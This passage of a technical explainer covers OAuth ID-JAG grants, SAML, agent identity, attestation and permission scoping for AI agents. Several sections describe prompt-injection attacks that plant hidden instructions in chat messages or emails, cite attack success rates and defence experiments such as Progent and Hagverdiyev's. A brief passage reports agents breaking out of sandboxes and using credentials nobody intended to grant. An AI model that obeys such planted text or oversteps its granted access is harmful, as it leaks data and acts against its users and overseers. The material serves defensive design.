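One of the older standards is also changing. A revised January 2026 draft of *Updates to OAuth 2.0 JSON Web Token (JWT) Client Authentication* (Jones, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) changes the audience rules, including those for grants of this kind, to fix a security vulnerability. Version 04 of the ID-JAG draft lists a later revision of that update among the documents it builds on.

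### Companies that use SAML

Many companies still use SAML for login, while ID-JAGs are JWTs. Parecki (2026) told the working group's mailing list that version 04 reflected feedback from implementers, especially those using SAML logins. SAML causes a different problem on each side of the connection.

If the vendor's application uses SAML, it has a SAML assertion about Alice instead of an ID token. It can exchange the assertion directly for an ID-JAG, but the assertion soon expires. Parecki and colleagues therefore describe how the application can first exchange the assertion for a refresh token from Acme's identity provider. The refresh token, which lasts 14 days in their example, lets the application request ID-JAGs without making Alice log in again each time.

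Okta, which sells identity provider software and employs Parecki, explains how to do this in *Enable Your SAML Requesting App for Cross App Access*. The guide tells developers to make the exchange immediately after checking the SAML response, before the application sends Alice to her next page, and never to keep the assertion afterwards. The application makes three more requests than in an ordinary login, for the refresh token, the ID-JAG and the access token. The exchange doesn't break SAML's rule against replay, because the application returns the assertion to the identity provider that issued it and doesn't use it for a second login.

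The refresh token also has an advantage over a stored assertion. When the application uses it to request an ID-JAG, the identity provider should look up Alice's current details and policy instead of reusing those from her login. If she has changed departments, the next ID-JAG can reflect that.

If the chat service uses SAML, it has a problem with identifiers. It knows Alice by the NameID in her SAML assertions, such as her email address, while the "sub" claim in the ID-JAG may be a user number that it has never seen. Version 04 adds an optional claim, "sub_id", for the SAML identifier. For Alice it might contain:

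```
"sub_id": {
  "format": "saml-nameid",
  "issuer": "saml.acme.example",
  "nameid": "alice@acme.example",
  "sp_name_qualifier": "saml.chat.example"
}
```

The last line ties the NameID to one service, because an identity provider can use different NameIDs for the same person at different services. The chat service must compare every part it normally uses to identify people, and may match on the NameID alone only if its policy explicitly allows it. It doesn't need to process any SAML for this, since it receives only the ID-JAG.

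The new claim gives attackers an opening because an ID-JAG now contains two issuers. As in the attack with Globex's SAML assertions, an administrator at Globex could sign an ID-JAG whose "sub_id" contains Acme's SAML issuer and Alice's NameID. A chat service that checked only the "sub_id" would give the administrator's client access to Alice's account. To prevent this, the service must first validate the ID-JAG using the "iss" claim, then accept the SAML issuer only if the service's own configuration links it to the issuer in "iss".

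Okta's *Enabling Cross App Access for SAML-Based Resource Apps* warns that the service should look up the issuer in its list of customers before it verifies the signature, and use only the keys on file for that customer. If it fetched keys from whatever issuer the token named, anyone could set up an identity provider and sign a token that the service would accept.

Including a "sub_id" also poses a privacy risk, because the vendor's application can read the ID-JAG. The claim may reveal an email address or a permanent employee number that the vendor didn't have before. Parecki and colleagues recommend including the claim only when the receiving service needs it.

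### SAML and ID-JAG compared

| Purpose | SAML login assertion | ID-JAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | XML | JWT of type "oauth-id-jag+jwt" |
| Who issued it | Issuer | iss |
| Whom it is about | NameID | sub, with sub_id for a SAML identifier |
| Who may accept it | AudienceRestriction: the relying service | aud: the tool's authorization server |
| Where to deliver it | Recipient | No field |
| Which request it answers | InResponseTo | No field |
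| Who may present it | Whoever delivers it | The client in client_id |
| Unique ID | ID | jti |
| Time of issue | IssueInstant | iat |
| Expiry | NotOnOrAfter, separately for login and for the whole assertion | exp |
| How the user logged in | AuthnStatement | auth_time, acr and amr, all optional |
| Facts about the user | AttributeStatement | Further claims, such as email |
| Which API | No field | resource, optional |
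| Which permissions | No standard field | scope, optional |
| What the recipient provides in return | A session on its website | An access token for its API |
| Reuse | Forbidden | Allowed until expiry, unless the server forbids it |

Most fields in an ID-JAG correspond closely to those in a SAML assertion. Two SAML fields missing from the ID-JAG, Recipient and InResponseTo, mainly protect a message as it passes through a browser. An ID-JAG doesn't pass through one, because the application receives it in direct reply to its own request. The ID-JAG adds fields for the client, the API and the permissions, which a SAML assertion would need for use with an API.

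SAML's browser login allows each assertion to be used only once, but Parecki and colleagues let a client submit the same ID-JAG again after its access token expires, as long as the ID-JAG is still valid. A server could use the "jti" claim to enforce single use, but they don't require this. Schwenkschuster and colleagues allow resubmission only if the server permits reuse, and they suggest limiting a grant to a single use as one defence against theft.

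Okta's guidance for developers is unclear about reusing an ID-JAG. It describes the "jti" claim as preventing replay attacks while the ID-JAG is valid, but also tells clients to resubmit the same ID-JAG for a new access token. A server that rejected every repeated "jti" would also reject these legitimate resubmissions.

With the lifetimes in the draft's examples, resubmitting an ID-JAG would hardly ever be useful. The access tokens last 86,400 seconds (one day), while the longest-lived ID-JAG lasts 1,000 seconds. By the time the client needs a new access token, the ID-JAG has been invalid for more than 23 hours. Resubmission helps only if access tokens expire sooner than ID-JAGs, or if a network failure prevents the server's first reply from reaching the client. A chat service with day-long access tokens could therefore accept each ID-JAG only once with almost no downside.

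Allowing reuse is less dangerous here than in SAML, because a thief would also need the vendor's credentials. The companies can also bind the ID-JAG to a cryptographic key that the client holds. But if a server accepts ID-JAGs from clients that have neither credentials nor such a key, anyone can use a stolen copy until it expires, so the server has good reason to adopt SAML's rule against reuse.

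## Identifying the agent as well as the user

A SAML login assertion has one subject, normally a person who has just authenticated. An ID-JAG also identifies the application that may use it. But suppose a message in one of Acme's customer channels offers a 40% discount that nobody approved. The chat service can trace the access token to Alice and to the vendor's application. The vendor may have been running thousands of copies of its software, with different models and instructions, and neither identifier shows which copy wrote the message.

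| Identity | Example | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | U20417 (Alice) | Whose account and rights the agent is using | Whether Alice asked for this action |
| Application | The vendor's client ID | Which registered software requested the token | Which agent or copy is acting |
| Running instance | An ID for one process | Where the request came from inside the vendor's systems | What the process will do next |
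| Model and configuration | A model name and version, and a fingerprint of the instructions | What the vendor intended to run | How the model will respond to a given input |

Otsuka and colleagues use a similar division, but treat the model and the configured agent as separate identities. Two deployments of one model have the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) but can behave quite differently if their system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) differ. The identities also change at different rates, since a model stays the same until someone retrains it, while a process may last only a few seconds.

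### How the application proves itself

The vendor's application must prove its identity to Acme's identity provider when it requests an ID-JAG, and again to the chat service's authorization server when it presents one. OAuth calls this client authentication. The simplest method is a client secret, in effect a password that the application shares with the server. Anyone who steals the secret from either of them can pose as the application.

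In the private_key_jwt method, the application writes a short-lived JWT with its own client ID as both issuer and subject and the server as audience, then signs it with the vendor's private key. A valid signature proves that the sender has access to that key, without the two sides sharing a secret.

The chat service then compares this client's ID with the client ID in the ID-JAG, which comes from Acme's records. If those records contain the wrong ID, the chat service refuses the request.

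### A web address as the client ID

Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, describe how to avoid keeping these records by hand. The vendor publishes a small file about its application and uses the file's web address as the client ID everywhere. With addresses and type names shortened, the file might contain:

```
{
  "client_id": "agent-vendor.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Sales Agent",
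  "grant_types": ["token-exchange", "jwt-bearer"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "agent-vendor.example/keys.json"
}
```

A server that receives this client ID fetches the file and checks that the ID inside is identical to the file's address. It then gets the vendor's public keys from the address in the last line and uses them to verify the application's signature. Acme's identity provider and all the tools can do this with the same ID, so Acme would need only one address per AI application instead of a separate record for each tool.

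The file is public, so it can contain public keys but no secrets. The vendor should avoid listing "none" as an authentication method, because a server that doesn't support private_key_jwt will then treat the application as one that can't prove its identity. ID-JAGs are poorly suited to such applications.

Version 03 of this draft, from November 2026, is not fully consistent with version 04 of the ID-JAG draft. Parecki and Smith prohibit a bare domain as a client ID because the file would have to replace the website's home page. The AI agent in the ID-JAG draft's example uses a bare domain, so a server that followed the newer rule would reject it.

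A client ID of this kind shows only that the application's vendor controls a web address. If the vendor lets its domain expire, the next person to register it can publish new keys and take over the application's identity. If the vendor moves the file, servers will treat the application as a new client, and earlier approvals may not carry over. The vendor also supplies the name and logo itself, so an impostor can copy them from a better-known product.

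Parecki and Smith expect many companies to approve particular addresses in advance instead of accepting any application that publishes a file. Acme would then have less bookkeeping but would still have to decide which vendors to trust.

### Why the client is not the actor

The vendor may run several agents through one application. Alice might use one to update customer records and another, still experimental, to draft sales messages. Both have the same client ID, so the chat service can't identify which one offered the discount.

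Parecki and colleagues warn that the authenticated client's identity is "not a substitute for actor identity", where the actor is the party using Alice's rights, in this case one of the two agents. Their draft lets an application send a separate token for the actor when it requests an ID-JAG, but does not define how the identity provider should check that token, leaving this to future documents. The check matters because an application could combine Alice's genuine ID token with a token for an agent that has no connection to her. If the identity provider validated each token without checking that they belonged together, it might certify that the experimental agent may act for Alice, although nobody had approved that.

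The IETF draft *OAuth Actor Profile* (April 2026) uses three identifiers. The subject identifies the party who authorizes the access, the client ID identifies the application's registration, and a subject inside the "act" claim identifies the actor. Another IETF draft, *OAuth Entity Profiles* (April 2026), adds labels that show whether a subject or client is a user, a service or an AI agent.

*Agent Identity in Tokens*, from Okta's identity product Auth0, describes an early-access feature based on the actor draft. After an ordinary login, Auth0 issues an access token with the user as subject and an agent ID in the "act" claim. Auth0 takes this ID from a link that an administrator has set up between the agent and a client. The vendor would probably need to register two clients to distinguish Alice's two agents this way. According to the documentation, clients linked to an agent can't use the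 "jwt_bearer" grant, which is how a client presents an ID-JAG, so it seems developers can't yet combine this feature with ID-JAGs on an Auth0 server.

### Identifying the running instance

An agent platform may start a new process for each task and delete it a minute later. If thousands of processes each hold the vendor's private key, a thief could steal it from any of them. Registering each process by hand as a separate client would take too long.

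Workload identity solves this by having the platform give each process a short-lived credential after checking what is running. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), and its reference software is called SPIRE. It works like this:

1. The vendor's administrators register an identity, such as "sales-agent", and the properties a process must have to receive it.
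2. A new process starts and asks the SPIRE program on its machine for a credential.
3. SPIRE checks the process's properties. These can include its operating-system user, its service account and a fingerprint of its container image, the package that holds its software.
4. If they match the registered properties, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or JWT with the identity's name.
5. The process uses the credential to authenticate to other systems.

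The check in step 3, called attestation, prevents another program on the same machine from getting the sales agent's credential just by asking for it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production.

The vendor can keep its OAuth private key in a central service that signs requests only for processes with a valid credential, so the processes never hold the key. Parecki and Smith describe a similar arrangement for mobile apps. The chat service receives every request under the same client identity, so the request doesn't show which process made it. Even a SPIFFE name may not identify the process, because processes that match the same registration can receive the same name.

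In *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, McGuinness (2026) proposes passing this information on. An attester, which vouches for the vendor's agents, gives the authorization server an identifier for the instance and details of its platform, model and runtime environment. The server can then put the instance's identity in the access token. The chat service could then give the vendor the ID of the process that offered the discount, and the vendor could look up that process's logs. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026, so tools can't be expected to support it yet.

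### What attestation can't show about behaviour

Attestation can show that the vendor's approved software is running. That reveals a good deal about what a conventional program will do, but much less about what an agent will do, because the model's behaviour also depends on what it reads. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a customer might post a message with hidden instructions to offer everyone a 40% discount, and the agent might follow them. The identity checks would not detect a problem, because the container image would be unchanged and the certificate and signature would still be valid.

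The fingerprint may not cover the model, because many agents call a model that another company hosts, and their container holds only the surrounding software. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that includes a fingerprint of the model's parameters in the agent's identity, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. They also discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which code is running inside them. These methods could expose a vendor that had secretly substituted a cheaper model, but they wouldn't stop the approved model from following a malicious message.

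Attestation is still worth having because it rules out altered software and unapproved versions, which makes an incident easier to investigate. But Acme shouldn't treat it as a reason to give an agent wider permissions.

### The OIDC-A proposal

Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, tries to put most of these identities into one token. Despite the version number, OIDC-A is one person's proposal for extending OpenID Connect. A token for Alice's agent might contain these claims, among others:

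```
{
  "iss": "idp.acme.example",
  "sub": "sales-agent-17",
  "aud": "chat.example",
  "delegator_sub": "U20417",
  "delegation_purpose": "update customer accounts",
  "agent_type": "assistant",
  "agent_provider": "agent-vendor.example",
  "agent_model": "example-model",
  "agent_version": "3.1",
  "agent_instance_id": "run-58c1",
  "agent_attestation": { (signed evidence) }
}
```

The type, provider, model, instance and delegator are mandatory. The delegator is whoever most recently passed authority to the agent, here Alice. The version, purpose and attestation are only recommended.

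In this example the agent is the subject and Alice is the delegator, whereas in an ID-JAG Alice is the subject. A chat service that finds accounts by the "sub" claim would look for a user called "sales-agent-17". Developers therefore can't move claims from one format to the other until they agree on whom "sub" refers to.

The proposal also, oddly, makes the model claim mandatory and attestation optional. Acme's signature proves that its identity provider issued the token, but the identity provider can't check which model is running on the vendor's servers. Without attestation, it can only pass on what the vendor has told it. The claim could be wrong even if the vendor is honest, for instance if the vendor's software sends simple requests to a smaller model. The proposal defines no claim for the system prompt, which can affect behaviour as much as the choice of model. The instance ID is probably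 more useful than the model claim, because it gives investigators a specific process to ask the vendor about.

### Alice's identity or an account of its own

Acme can let the agent use Alice's identity or give it a separate account with a human owner. If the agent uses Alice's identity, the chat service needs no new account, and the agent can't read channels that are closed to her. But unless the token also identifies the agent, Alice may get the blame for a message she never saw. This design also doesn't suit an agent that serves a whole team, since it would depend on one member's account.

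If the agent has its own account, it can have different permissions from Alice's and a separate record of its actions, and it can keep working when she changes jobs. But if the agent can read a confidential channel that Alice can't, she may be able to get the contents by asking it for a summary. Somebody also has to create the account, review its permissions and eventually remove it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells API software, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities.

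Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's directory product, supports both designs. Its access tokens identify the parties as follows:

| Situation | Subject | Actor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent acts for Alice | Alice | The agent identity |
| The agent acts for itself | The agent identity | The agent identity |
| The agent uses its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent identity |

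An agent identity in Entra has no credentials of its own. Administrators create it from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for all agents of that kind. A company could create one agent for North American sales and another for South American sales from the same blueprint, with separate permissions. But anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could request tokens for both agents. Microsoft advises services to log the blueprint's ID but not to base permissions on it, since that could give many agents access at once.

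Every new agent identity must have at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose and for deciding whether Acme still needs it. A technical owner, who manages settings and credentials, is optional. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors per agent, including up to five groups. With that many, people may not know who is responsible, so Acme would do better to name one person and a deputy.

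The separate user account is for systems that accept only users. It makes an agent easy to mistake for a person, because the token gives the subject's type as "user" and only an additional code shows that the account belongs to an agent. Microsoft's Graph activity logs record requests from these accounts as coming from users. An administrator has to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents.

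For Alice's agent, a token with Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor is usually best, since the work is hers and the agent shouldn't see more than she can. A separate account is better for an agent that a whole team shares. But an Entra agent identity can get tokens only in the directory where Acme created it, and can't reach resources in another company's directory. If the chat service's API accepts only tokens from its own authorization server, the agent still needs an ID-JAG or another grant that this server accepts.

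## Limiting what the agent may do, and what permissions cannot prevent

A token that identifies both Alice and her agent can still permit far more than the task requires. The simplest restriction is to write limits into the agent's instructions, such as "read only this channel" or "never delete anything". South and colleagues consider this approach one-sided. The model may not follow the instructions, and the service at the other end can't enforce them because it doesn't receive them. In their travel example, a user could give an agent her credit card details and tell it to stay within a budget. They would instead have her authorize the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit, which holds whatever the model does.

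### Scopes, resource indicators and user attributes

Scopes are the usual way to put limits into a token. Each service decides which scopes it offers and what they permit, so "messages.read" might include attachments at one chat service and exclude them at another. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth has no mapping between scopes and an agent's capabilities. Alice's agent summarises complaints, for example, but the chat service only has scopes for reading and posting messages.

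A resource indicator limits where a token works. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines an extension in which the client specifies the API it needs to reach, and the authorization server can then issue a token for that API alone. The "resource" line in the ID-JAG request has the same purpose. If the chat company also runs a file store, and one authorization server issues tokens for both, an unrestricted token for the chat API might also open Alice's files. SAML's audience restriction solves the same problem for assertions. WorkOS's *Resource Indicators in OAuth 2.0* (2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, warns that in many deployments a token issued for one application works at another.

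Companies can also base permissions on user attributes, as they do with SAML. Acme might let agents read customer records only for accounts in the employee's region. One rule then covers all 200 employees, and Alice's agent loses access to her old region's accounts when she transfers, if the service learns of the change. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes fine-grained scopes as central to this kind of access control, which can also tie permissions to the context and the task.

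### The agent gets what every party allows

When the agent acts for Alice, it should be able to do only what all the relevant limits permit:

```
effective permission =   user's rights
                       ∩ client's approved rights
                       ∩ scopes requested
                       ∩ tool's policy
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action is allowed only if it is in all four sets. Suppose Acme has approved the vendor's application to read and post messages and to archive channels. For this connection, the application has requested permission to read, post and delete. The chat service doesn't let outside applications send announcements to all staff.

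| Action by the agent | Alice's rights | Client's approved rights | Scopes requested | Chat service's policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read a customer channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Post in a customer channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the legal team's channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Delete a message | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
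| Archive a channel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Send an announcement to all staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The rule works only if the chat service checks Alice's rights as well as the token. The token contains the scope "messages.read" but no list of channels, so an API that checked only the scope would let the agent read the legal team's channel. If the agent has its own account, that account's rights replace Alice's in the formula.

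The sets have to contain actions rather than permission names, because the names can be misleading. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give the example of an API where "write" access includes reading. If Acme had approved "write" and the agent requested "read", a program that compared the names would find no match and refuse a request that Acme had approved.

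An intersection also considers each action separately. The agent may be allowed to read one customer's contract and to post in another customer's channel, but if it does both, it could reveal the contract. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore defines a scope with four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited combinations of actions X. Two scopes combine like this:

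```
(R₁ ∩ R₂,  A₁ ∩ A₂,  D₁ ∩ D₂,  X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

The symbol ∪ means union, so a combination that either scope prohibits stays prohibited. Restrictions can therefore only accumulate, which is useful when agents pass work to each other. To enforce them, the system needs a record of what the agent has already done, which an ordinary access token does not contain. *Bounded Agents* keeps a session history for this purpose, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

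### One channel or sixty

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise this week's complaints from a customer called Hartley and post the summary in the sales team's channel. Alice can read 60 channels. The agent needs to read only one, but the "messages.read" permission lets it read all 60. Limiting the agent to what Alice, Acme and the chat service all permit doesn't help, because all three permit reading in general.

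*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a scope like "files.read" leaves out: the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of calls, and an expiry when the task is finished. Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard, RFC 9396, can express some of these limits. A client can send a structured description of the access it wants, called authorization details, wherever it could send a scope for the same purpose. For the Hartley channel it might look like this:

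```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "channel_access",
    "locations": ["api.chat.example"],
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "hartley-support"
  }
]
```

The type determines how the chat service interprets the other fields. "Locations" identifies the API, "actions" lists what the agent is requesting to do, and "identifier" specifies the one channel it is requesting to read. A service can also define its own fields. In one of the standard's examples, a client requests permission to pay exactly €123.50 to a particular merchant's account.

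Developers have to be careful about how the fields combine, because an object that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" requests all four combinations. A client that only needs to read contacts and change photos must send two objects. Alice's agent also needs a second object for posting in the sales team's channel, because adding "post" to the object above would let the agent write to the customer.

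This precision requires work from every service. The chat service has to define and enforce the "channel_access" type, and the authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard doesn't define metadata to describe these types, so developers depend on private agreements and documentation. His draft would let clients look up the types automatically and let services tell a client which details are missing from its request. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, so software that enforces Acme's policy would have to understand the vocabulary of all ten tools.

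Some limits also depend on information the agent doesn't have yet. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to transfer a quarter of her balance from one bank to another. Nobody can write the correct amount into the permission until the agent has read the balance.

Even when a task is clear, it may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the published permissions for 517 Google APIs and for Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's main API for business data. Google often lists several scopes for one operation, any of which is sufficient, and leaves the choice to the developer. Suppose the chat service offered one scope for messages and files in customer channels, and another for messages alone in every channel. Either would let the agent read Hartley's complaints, and neither is a subset of the other. Acme would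 have to decide whether customer files or other teams' messages are more sensitive. The study derives its tasks from the structure of the permission tables rather than from real agents' work, so it shows that the problem exists in published permissions but not how often agents run into it.

### Experiments on matching permissions to tasks

People don't want to write new permissions each time Alice asks for something, so researchers have tried having language models do it. In the Cisco study *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) argue that Cross-App Access leaves this problem unsolved. Acme's identity provider can check whether the application may request a scope, but not whether Alice's task needs it. In their design, a trusted intermediary passes Alice's original request to the authorization server, which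 compares that request with the permissions the agent asks for.

To test this, they built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public MCP servers with 352 tools in total. They picked sets of one, two or three tools from the same server and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write three tasks for each set. The tasks were supposed to need the tools without asking for them directly. The researchers then simulated correct and incorrect requests. Four-fifths of the incorrect ones were for another tool on the same server, and the rest for a tool on a different server.

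They tried two methods. The similarity method has a model describe the ideal tool for the task, then checks whether the requested tool is the closest match among those available. The reasoning method simply asks GPT-4o whether each requested tool suits the task. On the test data, they performed as follows:

| Tools needed | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Similarity | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
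| 1 | Reasoning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Reasoning | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With three tools, the reasoning method refused 43% of the requests it should have approved (a recall of 57%), and 19% of the requests it did approve were wrong (a precision of 81%). The agent needs all three tools to finish, so if each decision were independent, it would get everything it needed only 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time. When the researchers combined the decisions for each task, the false negative rate was 0.78, close to the 0.81 that this calculation predicts.

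These error rates are too high for routine use, but they probably overstate the problem today, because current models are much more capable than GPT-4o. The wording of the task also matters, as recall with three tools was 0.86 on a second dataset, Toucan, where tasks tend to list their steps explicitly. A harder problem is that the authorization server belongs to the chat company, so setting the permissions of Alice's agent would mean sending her request, which may contain confidential information, to another company.

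*CAPMAS* (2026) uses a small model trained to match requests directly to API descriptions. On tasks from ASTRA and another dataset, XLAM, the model found exactly the right set of permissions about 91% of the time. It took 17 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before every task. But developers have to retrain it when services change, which takes about 100 minutes on one graphics processor. The 91% result isn't directly comparable with El Helou and colleagues' because the tests differ.

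Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the control between the agent and its tools instead of in the authorization server. A language model writes rules about which tools the agent can call and with what arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against the rules. The model also proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, the agent has to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

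1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading emails and posting messages. These expand the agent's access, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model restricts posting to that recipient, and the change takes effect automatically because it only narrows access.
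4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The rules don't allow sending email, and adding that permission would again need approval.

The software uses a logic solver to determine whether a change expands access, so a manipulated model can't disguise an expansion as a restriction.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the protection came mainly from the model's choice of rules. When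 a person reviewed the rules and expansions, the AgentDojo rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had relatively little to do.

Progent can work with the broad tokens that services already issue, so it is much easier to adopt than a new permission system at every tool. But the chat service can't verify that the vendor uses Progent, and when it runs as a separate proxy, the agent's built-in tools bypass it.

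*Beyond OAuth* treats Alice's request itself as the authorization. Its system, PAuth, works out which operations the request implies and allows only those. According to a later summary in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026), PAuth authorized all 100 test tasks without interruption when they were worded precisely, but only 71 as originally worded, because the others were underspecified. All 634 malicious calls triggered a permission prompt. The prompt protects Alice only if she reads it before clicking "Allow", and NIST's warning about approval fatigue gives reason to doubt that she will.

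### A redirected agent with a valid token

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority tricked it. Resource indicators address one version of this problem, in which a service accepts a token meant for another service. They can't address the version that prompt injection creates, because the token goes to the right service and only the agent's purpose has changed.

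Suppose somebody at Hartley posts a message with hidden instructions to collect other customers' prices and repeat them in the Hartley channel. The agent has to read that channel to do its job. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on in the same form, so it may treat the message as a command. If it does, the agent requests the other customers' channels from the chat service. The service can't distinguish this request from one that Alice wanted, because the token is genuine and current, the audience is correct, and Alice can read those channels. DPoP doesn't help, because the agent holds the key.

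How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 86% after only ten, so some attacks evidently kept failing when repeated. Anthropic has since released newer models, and Alice's agent uses an API instead of a screen, so these figures don't measure its risk. But they show that a low success rate per attempt is limited reassurance when an attacker can keep posting messages.

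Hagverdiyev's October 2026 experiment separates the model's mistake from its consequences. He wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, in which the agent reads text containing a malicious instruction. Five small models chose their next action, with ten runs per scenario. He submitted each chosen action, unchanged, to the same service under different kinds of authorization. One used a broad token, and three limited the agent to the actions and resources the task required.

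With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. Across all five models, the agents chose 2,054 actions outside their task, and the service carried out 1,649 of them. With the limited permissions, it carried out none. One of the three limited versions added DPoP, which made no difference to the number of harmful actions, as expected, because DPoP protects against stolen tokens and no tokens were stolen.

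The zero isn't surprising either, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. He supplied the correct permissions himself, and a service that enforces them will refuse anything else. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to find the correct permissions, which El Helou and colleagues' results suggest is the difficult part. The models were also much smaller than those that companies typically use for agents. But the experiment does show that narrow permissions can contain an attack without preventing it, because the models were just as compromised in every version and only the service's response changed.

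If Alice's agent has "messages.read" and a token that lasts a day, an attacker who redirects it could reach all 60 channels until the token expires. The attacker is already in the Hartley channel, so if the agent has permission to read only that channel, making the agent read it gains the attacker almost nothing. Shortening the token's lifetime offers limited protection, because software can copy thousands of messages in five minutes. It also helps little if the application can get another token automatically.

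An agent can still do harm while staying within its permissions. The agent needs to post in the sales team's channel, so a hidden instruction could make it falsely report that Hartley has no complaints, or that a manager has approved a discount. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what an agent writes. In one of Hagverdiyev's earlier trials, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the permissions allowed both because they didn't limit the number of payments. A service could prevent the duplicate by counting payments, but it has no comparable way to detect a false summary.

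Agents can also exceed their task by using access that nobody intended to give them. Newer models may do this less. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported such an improvement in Anthropic's latest model. The intersection rule limits each token separately, but an agent with several credentials can do whatever any of them allows. If Alice's agent can read a file on her laptop that contains an old administrator key for the chat service, a token for one channel no longer confines the agent to that channel.

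## Agents that run longer than a login, or without one

SAML is designed for a person who authenticates and then acts within a session. According to an IETF (2026) draft on use cases for agents, OAuth is similarly designed mainly for a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start. An ID-JAG requires neither the session nor the consent screen, but the vendor's application must show Acme's identity provider evidence that Alice has logged in to request an ID-JAG.

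Acme might run three agents that test this assumption:

- A quick agent answers Alice's question about Hartley and exits after 20 seconds.
- A clean-up agent spends eleven days merging duplicate entries in the customer-records service.
- A night agent starts at 02:00, when everyone is asleep, and posts a summary of new complaints for the sales team.

The quick agent fits the assumption well, since Alice has just logged in and is waiting for the answer. But its credential lasts much longer than it needs. The access tokens in the examples by Parecki and colleagues are valid for a day, 4,320 times as long as the agent runs. A thief who finds a token in a log file can use it for the rest of the day. A five-minute token would be enough, but the application has to make two requests per tool to get one. A vendor that starts thousands of quick agents will be tempted to give them all the same day-long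 token for Alice.

### A run of eleven days

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of a long run. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that one researcher and dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work from 7 to 17 August 2026. The agents worked largely on their own. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the researcher's mathematical input was occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

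The project was internal, and proving a theorem requires little access to other companies' services, so it is better evidence of how long agents can work than of how they should log in. But the run lasted 264 hours, and the ID token in Parecki and colleagues' agent example lasts one hour. If the agents had needed the chat service throughout, and each new token had required a login, someone would have had to log in every hour for eleven days, including at night.

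A long task can run across many short agent sessions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project in which 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions. In the Fermat project, the agents failed at first because they lost track of the overall state, and succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared record of what remained to be proved. Acme's clean-up task could similarly pass through hundreds of processes, and its permission to continue has to outlast all of them.

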